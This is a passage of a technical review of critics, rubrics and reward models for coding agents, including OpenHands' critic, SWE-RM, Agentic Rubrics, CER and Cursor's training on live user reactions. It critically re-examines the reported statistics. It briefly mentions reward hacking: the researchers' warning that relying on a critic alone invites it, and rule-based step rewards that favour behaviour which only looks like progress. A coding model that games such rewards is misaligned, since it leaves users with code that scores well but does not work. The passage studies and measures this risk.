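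On the 148 SWE-bench tasks with mixed results, the outcome-trained critic picked a passing attempt 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random picking. The researchers conclude that passing tests is misaligned with real-world outcomes. But because this critic couldn't recognise test-passing code, its results can't show whether recognising such code would help to predict merges.

The critic may have had too little training data. It learned from only 4,238 runs, and its picks got worse as the number of attempts grew, falling from 49.2% with two attempts to 45.6% with eight. Some of Shum and colleagues' critics with little training data also got worse with more attempts. A better test of transfer would be to run a critic on production segments after it has done well on benchmarks.

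### How well the critic predicts production outcomes

The table gives the AUC on production segments for each critic trained with production data. Each critic is scored on the outcome it was trained to predict.

| Training label | Without rubrics | With rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Survival | 0.65 | 0.69 (floor rule), 0.54 (rounding), 0.51 (regression) |

The best critic, with an AUC of 0.69, has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.87. Critics that approve almost every segment have a precision of 0.54, so about 54% of the test segments must be successes. Out of 100 segments, the best critic would therefore approve about 78, of which 47 succeed, and reject about 22, of which 15 fail. Its rejections are more informative than its approvals, because a rejection lowers the chance of success from 54% to about a third, while an approval raises it only to 60%.

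The paper also reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but F1 is not very informative here. Every merge critic scores 0.85 or 0.86, including the one with an AUC of 0.48. About three-quarters of the test segments were merged, so approving all of them would earn the same score.

### Is survival a better label than a merge?

Wang and colleagues prefer survival to merges as a training label. OpenHands supports this choice by citing an AUC of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merges, but those figures come from critics trained with rubrics. Without rubrics, the AUCs are nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.64.

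Rubrics therefore account for most of the quoted gap, partly by making the merge critic worse. AUCs were also lower with rubrics under two of the three ways of using the survival label. The 0.69 is the best of three survival results but is compared with a single merge result, and the researchers describe no separate validation data for choosing among the three. Picking the highest score on the test set tends to overstate how well a critic will do on new data.

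A second problem is that the two critics predict different things. A higher AUC for survival could mean that survival is a better label, or only that it is easier to predict. The floor rule, for example, favours small changes, and a critic can get the size of a change from the log. All 1,083 test segments with a survival label also have a merge label, so the researchers could have scored both critics on both outcomes, but they do not report that comparison.

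The survival and merge critics can be compared on SWE-bench, although it measures only whether attempts pass tests. With rubrics, the best survival critic picks a passing attempt on 73.8% of the mixed tasks and the merge critic on 72.1%, a difference of two or three tasks. Without rubrics, the figures are 63.6% and 57.1%, a difference of about ten tasks, which is suggestive but could still be chance. In survival's favour, its critics did at least as well with only about half as many labelled production segments to learn from.

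The researchers make a reasonable argument for survival, which gives each segment its own score and should depend less than a merge does on a reviewer's availability. Their experiments do not yet establish that training on survival produces a better critic.

### Choosing among eight attempts

The critic's 15.9-point gain on the mixed tasks has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 23 points, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

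An appendix table on training length supports the estimated gain of about 4.7 points over the whole benchmark. The critic scores 77.8% and random picking scores 73.2%, apparently on all 500 tasks. These rates imply that all eight attempts passed on about 280 tasks and none passed on about 72. A perfect critic would therefore reach about 85.6%, so this one achieves a little over a third of the possible gain over random picking.

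Most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts. The critic reaches 66.7% with two attempts, 72.6% with four and 73.8% with eight. The survival critic without rubrics peaks at 68.7% with four attempts, then falls to 63.6% with eight, which looks like overoptimisation.

These differences are much larger than the AUCs would suggest. On SWE-bench, the critic trained only on benchmark runs has an AUC of 0.59 and the best critic has 0.62, yet the first does far worse than random at picking attempts and the second does far better. This is because AUC compares attempts across all tasks, while Best@K compares attempts at the same task.

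Suppose an agent makes four attempts at an easy bug and four at a hard one. On the easy bug, a critic gives the three successes 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and the one failure 0.90. On the hard bug, it gives the one success 0.10 and the three failures 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The critic picks a failure both times. But it orders nine of the 16 pairs of a success and a failure correctly, because every attempt on the easy bug scores higher than every attempt on the hard one, so its AUC is 0.56, slightly better than guessing.

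The same problem affects the AUC of 0.69 on production data. A user's request normally leads to one attempt, so production records can't be used to test whether the critic would choose well between two attempts at the same request. Part of the critic's AUC may come from recognising easy requests, careful users or projects that merge quickly.

It is also unclear how much the production outcomes contribute to selection. With rubrics, the merge critic and two of the three survival critics reach between 72% and 74%, despite learning from different outcome labels. This suggests that the rubric labels, or the number of production segments, matter more than which outcome is used. A run that kept the production segments and their rubric labels but used only test results as outcomes would be a useful control, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

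More training did not help selection either. The critic already reached 78.0% over all tasks after 2,000 of the 9,658 training steps, peaked at 78.4% after 6,000, and finished at 77.8%. These scores differ by at most three tasks. The paper does not report how the AUC on production outcomes changed during training, so the later data may have improved it.

### One model or two

Wang and colleagues also tested selection separately for each model. The table shows how many points each critic gained over random selection on tasks with mixed results.

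| Critic | Sonnet 4.5, best of 4 | Opus 4.5, best of 4 | Both models, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival, no rubrics | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival and rubrics, floor rule | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival and rubrics, rounding | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival and rubrics, regression | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The researchers think the critic without rubrics overfitted to Sonnet, learning cues that identify good work by that model but lead it to misjudge Opus's work. They say that rubric-trained critics show gains on both models, but only two of the three do, and those gains are small. Even if all 148 tasks had mixed results for each model, the standard error would be nearly four points, so the gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points could both be due to chance. The 8.1-point loss on Opus is larger but also uncertain.

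The best critic gains 3.9 points when it chooses among Sonnet's attempts and 2.6 among Opus's, but 15.9 when it chooses from both (last column). The larger number of attempts does not explain the difference, because the gain is still 14.8 points with only four attempts drawn from both models.

A likely explanation is that the critic can tell the models apart and scores one of them higher. The regression critic's results fit this explanation. It does slightly better than random within each model but 12.3 points worse than random when the attempts are pooled, as would be expected if it gave higher scores to the weaker model's attempts. The critic trained only on benchmark runs has the same pooled result, 45.6%.

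If these two critics nearly always picked the weaker model, that model's success rate on the mixed tasks would be about 46%. The pooled average is 57.9%, so the stronger model's rate would be about 70%. Always choosing the stronger model would then gain about 12 points without any critic. Judging individual attempts would account for only the remaining three or four of the 15.9 points, which is close to the gains within each model.

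The calculation is rough, because the paper does not give the models' separate success rates. The critic may also have real skill at judging which model did better on each task. Comparing it with a rule that always picks the stronger model would settle this, but the paper does not report that baseline. For someone who runs a single model, the relevant gains are the smaller ones, which come to about one point when spread over all 500 tasks.

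### Early stopping

Generating eight attempts takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that can stop earlier. The agent makes one attempt at a time and stops at the first that scores above 0.5, or after eight attempts. They averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the stored attempts. For the best critic, they report a gain of 17.7 points over random selection, with 1.35 attempts on average.

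The reported 83% reduction in computation from early stopping is correct relative to making all eight attempts. But random selection doesn't need eight attempts, since a single attempt has the same expected success rate. Compared with one attempt, early stopping uses 35% more computation.

The size of the gain is also puzzling. Adding 17.7 points to the random rate on the mixed tasks gives 75.6%, which is higher than the 73.8% the same critic reaches by comparing all eight attempts. With an average of 1.35 attempts, at most 35% of tasks can have gone beyond the first attempt. To produce a 17.7-point gain, at least half of those tasks would have had to change from failure to success, even if none changed from success to failure. When the critic compares two attempts on every task, it gains only 8.9 points.

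The problem is clearer with the critic trained only on benchmark runs, which picks worse than random from two, four or eight attempts but has a reported gain of 12.9 points from early stopping. A critic that accepted every first attempt would gain nothing, and one that tended to accept failures would lower the score. The 0.5 threshold could separate good attempts from bad even if the highest scores were misleading, but the paper gives no evidence that it does.

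The definition also omits which attempt counts when all eight score below the threshold. If the researchers counted such a task as solved whenever any attempt had passed, a critic that rejected almost everything would look good, because every mixed task has at least one success. This could explain the 12.9 points, since the critic with that result used 5.12 attempts on average. It can't explain the 17.7 points, because with an average of 1.35 attempts, no more than 5% of tasks can have reached the eighth attempt.

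A mismatched baseline would explain both figures. The average success rate is 73.2% over all 500 tasks but 57.9% on the mixed ones. If the researchers ran early stopping on all the tasks and subtracted the lower rate, they would overstate every critic's gain by 15.3 points. The gains in the table exclude those points.

| Critic | Best@8 gain, mixed tasks | Reported early-stopping gain | Gain minus 15.3 | Average attempts |
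|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | −12.3 | +12.9 | −2.4 | 5.12 |
| Merge, no rubrics | −0.8 | +13.7 | −1.6 | 4.13 |
| Merge and rubrics | +14.2 | +18.4 | +3.1 | 1.44 |
| Survival, no rubrics | +5.7 | +19.1 | +3.8 | 1.76 |
| Survival and rubrics, floor rule | +15.9 | +17.7 | +2.4 | 1.35 |
| Survival and rubrics, rounding | +14.2 | +18.4 | +3.1 | 1.48 |
| Survival and rubrics, regression | −12.3 | +12.8 | −2.5 | 4.80 |

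After the correction, every critic that picks better than random gains from early stopping, and every critic that picks worse loses. The best critic's gain of 2.4 points over all tasks would equal about 8 points on the mixed tasks, close to what it gains by comparing two attempts. The pattern fits well, but the paper does not give the raw success rates needed to confirm it. Without them, the 17.7 points should not count as evidence of what early stopping achieves.

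### Fine-tuning on selected segments

To test how well the critic selects training data, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open coding model, on three sets of 3,673 production segments. They picked one set at random, one from the segments the critic scored highest, and one from the segments whose code had survived completely. They then tested each resulting model on SWE-bench Verified.

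| Training data | Tasks solved out of 500 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Critic's highest scores | 239 | 47.8% |
| Complete survival | 252 | 50.4% |

The model trained on critic-selected data solved six more tasks than the base model and eight more than the model trained on randomly selected data. Each model's success rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference between two models, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 3.2 points, or 16 tasks. Neither difference is therefore distinguishable from zero, and the results don't establish the researchers' claim that the critic's choices improved the model and random ones did not.

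Because all the models attempted the same tasks, a paired test could be more sensitive. It would count only the tasks that one model solved and the other did not. A six-task lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the two models differed on fewer than ten of the 500 tasks, which is very unlikely after fine-tuning. The 19-task lead of the survival-selected data would be significant if the models differed on no more than 93 tasks, but the paper does not report how many they differed on. It also reports one training run per dataset, so random variation in training adds further uncertainty.

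Even if the 19-task lead is real, it might not come from choosing code that survived. Every segment in the selected set produced code that reached a pull request, while the random set came from all production segments, including requests that may have needed no code. Training on any segments with committed code might help just as much. A comparison with a random set drawn only from segments that have a survival label, whatever its value, would separate the two explanations.

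The selection task was also hard because the critic kept only the top 2.4% of about 152,000 segments. The stricter the cut, the more it favours segments whose scores are too high by mistake. A milder cut, such as discarding the lowest-scoring half, might suit a critic with an AUC of 0.69 better, but the researchers did not report one.

### No test as a training reward

Wang and colleagues present the critic as a possible reward model for reinforcement learning, but they report no run that used it this way. Their fine-tuning experiment was a single round of selection, which optimizes against the critic much less than reinforcement learning would.

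They also report no direct measure of calibration, which Shum and colleagues consider important for a reward. They infer that rubrics improve calibration because the rubric-trained critic stops after 1.35 attempts on average, compared with 1.76 for the critic without rubrics. But stopping earlier shows only that more scores exceed 0.5. A critic that gave every attempt 0.9 would always stop after one, however often the attempts failed. The researchers warn that relying on the critic alone could lead to reward hacking.

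### Use since release

OpenHands has built the critic into OpenHands Cloud and Agent Canvas, where it checks an agent's work before the code is pushed (Wang and Smith, 2026). In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith say that the critic predicts production outcomes with high accuracy, but they give no new figures for it. Their detailed production results, such as a 58% shorter mean time to merge, are for a separate code-review bot.

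The product also uses the critic in a way the offline tests did not cover. In the early-stopping experiment, a low score led to a new, independent attempt. OpenHands' *Critic*, the guide for Agent Canvas, says that a low score instead sends the same agent back to continue the same conversation. That could work better because the agent gets feedback, or worse because its earlier mistakes stay in its context. OpenHands' *Iterative Refinement with Critic Model Example* demonstrates the feature on a small word-counting program but does not measure how often the extra rounds help. It uses a weaker model and a higher threshold to make several rounds more likely. Both pages still label the critic experimental.

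Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the released critic by early December 2026. The OpenHands model page has shown 22 downloads in a month, not counting people who use the hosted version. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) includes the method in its survey of verifiers for coding agents but leaves comparisons with such methods to future work.

The closest outside evidence comes from a test of the rubric list without the trained critic. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had language models use the OpenHands rubrics to judge eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. When Nemotron 3 Ultra made the attempts, the top-scored attempt passed on 58.4% of tasks, compared with 58.6% for random picking. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 62.0% and 64.5%. The list of faults alone did not help in choosing between attempts. This does not show that the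 trained critic fails, because that critic learns how much weight to give each behaviour, and the models and agent software also differed from those in the original tests. The paper's results for an "OpenHands Critic" are for the company's earlier critic, from April 2025.

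## Critics and rubrics made without deployment data

Few research groups have records of real use like those from OpenHands, so most critics for coding agents learn from test results or rely on a language model's judgment of the code. Test results are easy to collect because anyone with a set of tasks scored by tests can run an agent thousands of times and label every attempt. Some of the resulting critics predict test results well, and a few have worked as training rewards. It is much less clear whether higher scores mean more useful code.

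### Critics that learn from test results

In 2024, Pan and colleagues released early critics of this kind, called verifiers, alongside the SWE-Gym tasks. The version that later work uses for comparison was trained on 2,636 runs in 11 projects and accepts at most 32,000 tokens.

Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM in much the same way on far more data. It reads a whole run and the final patch, without executing any code. Its training label is whether the patch passed the tests. The model answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the request, and its score is the relative probability of YES:

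score = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO))

The researchers collected over 400,000 runs by three models on four sets of tasks. They discarded unusable runs, such as incomplete ones, and tasks that no attempt had solved, because such tasks often have unfair tests. About 100,000 runs remained. SWE-RM reads up to 256,000 tokens, which was enough for every run in their test. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of them.

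SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% by choosing among 32 attempts at each task. It raised the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max's rate from 67.0% to 74.6%. With the older SWE-Gym critic choosing, the rates were only 51.2% and 65.4%, slightly worse than a single average attempt. Yet the two critics had almost the same AUC on Flash's attempts, 0.783 for SWE-RM and 0.776 for the SWE-Gym critic. As with Wang and colleagues' critics, AUC pooled over all tasks did not reliably show how well a critic chose between attempts at one task. The SWE-Gym critic's shorter reading limit probably also hurt its choices.

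Hu and Chong trained a critic, SWE-Critix, that also explains its verdict. GPT-5.5 compared passing and failing runs on the same task and explained why their results differed. Hu and Chong first trained a 30-billion-parameter model on these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the test results. Its accuracy on 43,445 held-out runs rose from 57% to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second.

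However, 66% of those runs had passed, so a critic that always answered "pass" would have matched the first stage. On one of the three task sets, R2E-Gym, even the final model was right only 62% of the time, while always answering "pass" would have been right 68% of the time. Across all three sets, the final model missed 36% of the failing runs. Hu and Chong have not yet tried the model as a reward.

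### Why good picks did not guarantee a good reward

Two early, small versions of SWE-RM were nearly equal as selectors but behaved very differently as rewards. Both learned from 20,000 runs. The version that supported steady training learned from several sets of tasks, with two passing runs for every failing one. The other led to collapse, and its runs all came from a single set, with four failing for every one that passed.

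A selector's result depends only on which attempt scores highest, but a reward uses every score. If a failing attempt scores above a passing one, training favours the wrong attempt, even when a third attempt has the top score. Shum and colleagues therefore recommend checking a critic's AUC and calibration error as well as its picks. To compute the calibration error, they group attempts with similar scores, compare each group's average score with its success rate, and average the gaps. Suppose a critic scores half the attempts 0.9 and the other half 0.2, and 60% of the first half and 30% of the second succeed. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so the error is 0.2.

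Calibration error is an imperfect warning sign, though. A critic that halved every score would be poorly calibrated, but the researchers' group-based training would produce the same advantages because it divides by the group's standard deviation. This kind of training depends on the order and relative spacing of scores within each task. Neither metric measures that directly, because both pool all the tasks.

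The best reward in the experiments combined the SWE-RM score with test results. A passing attempt received 1 plus its SWE-RM score, a failing attempt received only the score, and an unfinished one received the score minus 0.5. Passing attempts kept their advantage, and the SWE-RM score could still distinguish attempts with the same test result. A model trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for a model trained with tests alone. The table gives success rates on four other benchmarks.

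| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent. The combined reward also came first on the other four benchmarks, but these results come from the same trained models, so they don't show that a second training run would give the same result. The damage from the poorly calibrated critic is much too large to be chance. That critic was trained on only 5,000 runs and had a lower AUC, so calibration may not be the only cause.

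With SWE-RM as the only reward, the model improved quickly at first but levelled off lower than with the combined reward. It still roughly matched test-only training on the four other benchmarks. SWE-RM makes it possible to train on tasks that have no tests, but the critic itself was trained on about 100,000 test results.

### A checklist written from the repository

A language model can also judge a patch without any training on labelled runs. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the repository for each issue and write a checklist. The criteria cover the scope of the edits, the requirements in the issue, code hygiene (such as not weakening tests) and expected behaviour when the code runs. Each has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the issue, the checklist and the final patch, and marks each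 criterion as met or not. The score is the weighted share of criteria met.

For the leap-day bug, a checklist might require the patch to accept 29 February in leap years (weight 3), reject 29 February 1900 (3), edit only the date parser (2) and add no new dependency (1). A patch that fails only the 1900 criterion would score 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67.

The researchers tested several methods of choosing among 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task.

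| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Language model judging the patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Agentic Rubrics did best for both agents, but asking a language model to judge the patch directly already gave most of the gain over random choice. The checklist added another 3.5 and 4.0 points for the two agents. Access to the repository seems to matter, because checklists written from the issue alone scored 4.0 points lower for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 lower for Qwen3-Coder. The method costs about $0.29 per task for 16 attempts, compared with $0.52 for agent-written tests.

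The quality of a checklist depends heavily on the model that writes it. When Qwen3-32B wrote the checklists for Qwen3-Coder's attempts, the success rate was only about 43%. Even good checklists can be too prescriptive. The projects' original human fixes, all of which pass the tests, averaged 0.82 on Sonnet's checklists and lost points mainly for editing places other than those specified. Raghavendra and colleagues leave the use of checklists as a training reward, and the risk of reward hacking, to future work.

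### Advice and scores during a run

A critic that runs only on the final patch can't stop an agent from spending 100 steps on a wrong idea. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to give an agent written advice while it works. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the run so far and its own earlier advice. It looks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a general change of approach without writing code. The agent itself is not trained further.

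The critics learned by imitating advice that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for runs on 500 training tasks. Some went through a second training stage, in which a language model picked the best of ten pieces of advice as an example to follow and the worst as an example to avoid. Neither stage used test results as labels.

For each of six agents, the best trained critic raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, improving from 21.6% to 37.6%. Much of that gain probably came from getting the agent to finish, since it submitted its work in 83.4% of runs, up from 36.0%. Even an untrained critic raised its success rate to 29.8%, so regular interruptions and reminders about the step limit may explain about half the gain. Finishing more often can't explain every result, because o3-mini almost always submitted its work and still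 improved from 19.0% to 29.4%. On 300 tasks in other programming languages, the two agents tested gained only 2.0 points each.

It can also be hard to tell when a critic that gives advice is solving the task itself. With Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of tasks when the advice was general and 40.6% when it was detailed and could include specific code. In 23 of 50 sampled runs with detailed advice, more than 30% of the final patch's lines came directly from the critic, compared with one run with general advice. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained their small critics to give general advice, since a small model is unlikely to write better code than the agent.

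Other step-level critics, often called process reward models, give each action a numerical score. *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) trained one on more than 15,000 steps. The labels came from hand-written rules that gave credit for signs of progress, such as opening a relevant file, editing the right one or avoiding repetition. The critic reads the issue, the recent history and several possible next actions, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

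On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the critic cut the average run from 15.2 steps to 12.2, but the success rate fell from 57% to 51% and the cost per task rose from $0.029 to $0.053. A drop of six tasks could be due to chance. The critic's scores are stronger evidence of a problem, because they averaged 0.489 on solved tasks and 0.482 on unsolved ones. The rules rewarded behaviour that looked like progress but was almost unrelated to success. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a rubric to score steps, both as a training reward and to discard weak actions during a run.

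### Predicting the result before a run ends

Yao and colleagues score unfinished runs, but they ask whether the whole run is likely to succeed, not whether the latest action was good. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), works in rounds:

1. The agent starts eight runs on a task and pauses them after 20 steps.
2. A language model compares the partial runs and writes a weighted rubric for this task and stage. It also receives lessons about judging that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from other tasks, using cases where an earlier judge had disagreed with the tests.
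3. The model scores every partial run on the rubric, citing evidence from the run.
4. The agent extends the most promising runs for another 20 steps, with eight new continuations in total. CER stops extending any continuation that scores below the run it came from.
5. When the step budget runs out, the agent finishes the selected run.

The researchers compared CER with critics and rubrics that choose among eight independent attempts. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified.

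| Method of choosing | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands rubrics, without a trained critic | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| OpenHands critic from April 2025, best cutoff | 60.4% | 64.6% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Adaptive Rubrics | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| CER, 20 steps | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| CER, 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

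The 2025 OpenHands critic was trained on test results, so its weak performance is not evidence about the 2026 critic. Adaptive Rubrics is a baseline that the researchers built themselves. It generates its criteria from all the finished attempts, so the criteria can focus on how the attempts differ.

Some of the older methods were at a disadvantage. SWE-RM was trained mainly on Qwen3-Coder's runs, and it beat random choice by only about three points for these newer agents. Agentic Rubrics originally used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write its checklists, but here Nemotron and Qwen wrote their own. The resulting scores were often too coarse to separate attempts, and attempts tied for first place on 57% of Nemotron's tasks and 89% of Qwen's.

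CER with 60 steps also has the advantage of directing the search for a solution, while the other methods only choose among finished attempts. The 20-step result is a fairer test of judgement, since CER chooses only once, among eight partial runs. With 20 steps, CER still beat every method that used Nemotron's finished runs, though it fell slightly behind Adaptive Rubrics for Qwen. It also used 3.96 million tokens per Nemotron task, compared with about 25 million to generate and judge eight full runs. The best methods are only a few points apart, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the experiment and measure chance variation.

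CER's lessons come from test results on other tasks in the same benchmark, and more than half of the lessons it retrieved came from the same repository as the current task. The method might therefore do worse on an unfamiliar project. In a check on 100 tasks, removing the lessons lowered the success rate by 1.3 points for Nemotron and 2.3 for Qwen. Judging each partial run without seeing the others lowered it more, by 4.0 and 3.0 points.

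Yao and colleagues also used early scores as a training reward for Qwen 3.5 9B. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rubric for each training task from past attempts and their test results. During training, the agent stopped after 40 steps and a cheaper model scored its work against the rubric. The share of held-out tasks solved rose from 44.5% before training to 51.6%, compared with 49.7% after training on full runs with test rewards. The reported margins of about one point don't include variation between training runs. CER used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting those used to collect the past attempts and write the rubrics.

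This result is surprising because the rubric and the tests agreed on which of two attempts was better only 60.9% of the time. One likely reason for the result is that the rubric provides a signal on more groups of attempts, which may make up for that signal being noisier. The test-based run discarded 34.3% of its groups because every attempt in the group had the same reward, while CER discarded only 9.9%.

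The scores are useful only for comparing runs of the same length, because the judge gives longer runs higher scores. On a fixed set of runs, the average score rose from 0.43 after 10 steps to 0.85 after 100, although the final results were the same. CER avoids this problem in training by stopping every run at the same step and subtracting the group's average score.

### Comparing attempts with the same test result

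In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) handle groups of attempts with identical test results without using a separate critic. After a batch of attempts, the model being trained compares pairs of its own attempts at the same task, but only if both got the same test result. It reads the official fix, which it can't see while working on the task, and shortened records of both attempts. For failed attempts, it decides which made more useful progress, for example by finding the right file. It also rates its preference as slight, clear or strong.

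The training program turns these preferences into a small bonus or penalty. In the main experiments, it applied this only to failed attempts, which earned between −0.15 and 0.15, while passing attempts still earned 1. Even if the model judges its own work badly, a failure can't earn more than a pass.

On SWE-bench Verified, this raised Qwen3-14B's average success rate from 31.0% with test rewards alone to 33.2% after 270 training steps, and from 32.1% to 34.7% with a budget of 400 steps. Qwen3-32B improved from 34.4% to 35.5%. When the researchers replaced the model's preferences with random bonuses of the same size, the 14B model reached only 30.9%, so the preferences themselves seem to help. The gains are small, and the researchers measured variation by evaluating a trained model repeatedly, not by repeating the training.

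### The limits of test success as a measure

These methods differ in what they read and learn from (shown in the next table), but success nearly always means that the final code passes its tests.

| Critic | Input | Training labels | Output | Use tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | Full run and patch | Test results | Score from 0 to 1 | Choosing attempts; training reward |
| SWE-Critix | Full run | Test results and a stronger model's explanations | Verdict with reasons | Telling passes from failures |
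| Agentic Rubrics | Repository, issue and patch | None in the main version | Checklist score | Choosing attempts |
| *Steer, Don't Solve* critics | Run so far | A stronger model's advice | Written advice | Guiding a frozen agent |
| SWE-Shepherd | Issue, recent steps and possible action | Hand-written rules | Score for the action | Choosing the next action |
| CER | Group of partial runs | No trained critic; test results shape its lessons and training rubrics | Score for each run | Guiding search; training reward |
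| Self-comparison | Two shortened runs and the official fix | No separate labels | Preference | Addition to a test reward |

Choosing code that passes its tests helps, because code that fails them is rarely acceptable. But if a critic always picked passing code and used no other criterion, maintainers like those in METR's study would still send back about 60% of its picks.

High scores for predicting test results, such as Agentic Rubrics' AUC of 0.886, also can't be compared with the 0.69 that Wang and colleagues' critic achieved on code survival. Survival is probably harder to predict because it also depends on the user and the project, while passing tests depends mostly on the patch. None of these critics has a reported AUC on merges, surviving code or user replies.

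Raghavendra and colleagues looked for signs that their checklists detect problems that tests miss. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, they asked GPT-5 whether the failed criteria pointed to something important. It judged 54% of them useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were mainly redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. No maintainer checked these judgements, and GPT-5 had also graded the patches.

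Measuring only test success can lead researchers to drop a useful signal. Wu and colleagues tried giving bonuses to passing attempts too, favouring targeted fixes over brittle or unnecessary changes, which is close to what METR's maintainers wanted. Compared with bonuses for failures alone, this left the average success rate almost unchanged, at 33.1% against 33.2%, and lowered the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries from 46.6% to 44.6%. The researchers therefore preferred bonuses only for failures. But a test-based benchmark doesn't measure how clean a patch is, so the bonuses for passing attempts could have improved the code without raising the score. To find out, maintainers would need to compare passing patches from the two trained models without knowing which model wrote them.

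## Company reports of training on live user behaviour

A company with a popular coding tool can record when users accept, delete or complain about a model's work, and train the model directly on those reactions without building a critic. Cursor, an AI code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of such training, and Alibaba's Qwen Team has trained models on stored replies from the company's own engineers. These reports are valuable because few outsiders have comparable data, but the companies chose the measures, ran the tests and decided what to publish.

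SpaceX completed its $60 billion acquisition of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and the product became Grok Build at the end of November, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Cursor published its two main accounts of training on user behaviour before both changes.

### When a code completion is worth showing

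Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts a developer's next edit while they type, and the developer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Users accept or reject each suggestion almost at once, so labels are plentiful and arrive quickly.

Tab showed too many suggestions that users didn't want. GitHub Copilot had dealt with this problem by adding a filter, in effect a small critic. The filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They instead trained the completion model itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

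In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is therefore 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Since showing nothing earns 0, the model gets the highest average reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. The reward Cursor uses in practice also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

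Acceptance data can't determine the right threshold for showing a suggestion. Setting it at 25% assumes that an unwanted suggestion does a third as much harm as a wanted one does good. If interruptions bother developers more than that, the threshold should be higher.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes and users typed about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Developers got fewer interruptions without losing useful suggestions, but the figures are weak evidence that the suggestions improved. They also don't show whether users kept the code they accepted.

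Cursor's training method needs data from the current model. If an update made the model rarely suggest the long blocks of code that users had often rejected, the old records would still be full of those blocks and have few examples of what the new model suggests instead. Cursor therefore deploys each new version and collects users' reactions to it before the next update. Deployment and collection together take 1.5 to 2 hours.

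### Updating a coding agent every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a simulated training environment can reproduce a developer's computer fairly well, but not the developer. Training on real sessions avoids simulating the developer.

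Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs it on a set of benchmarks to check that it hasn't become worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the model being trained.

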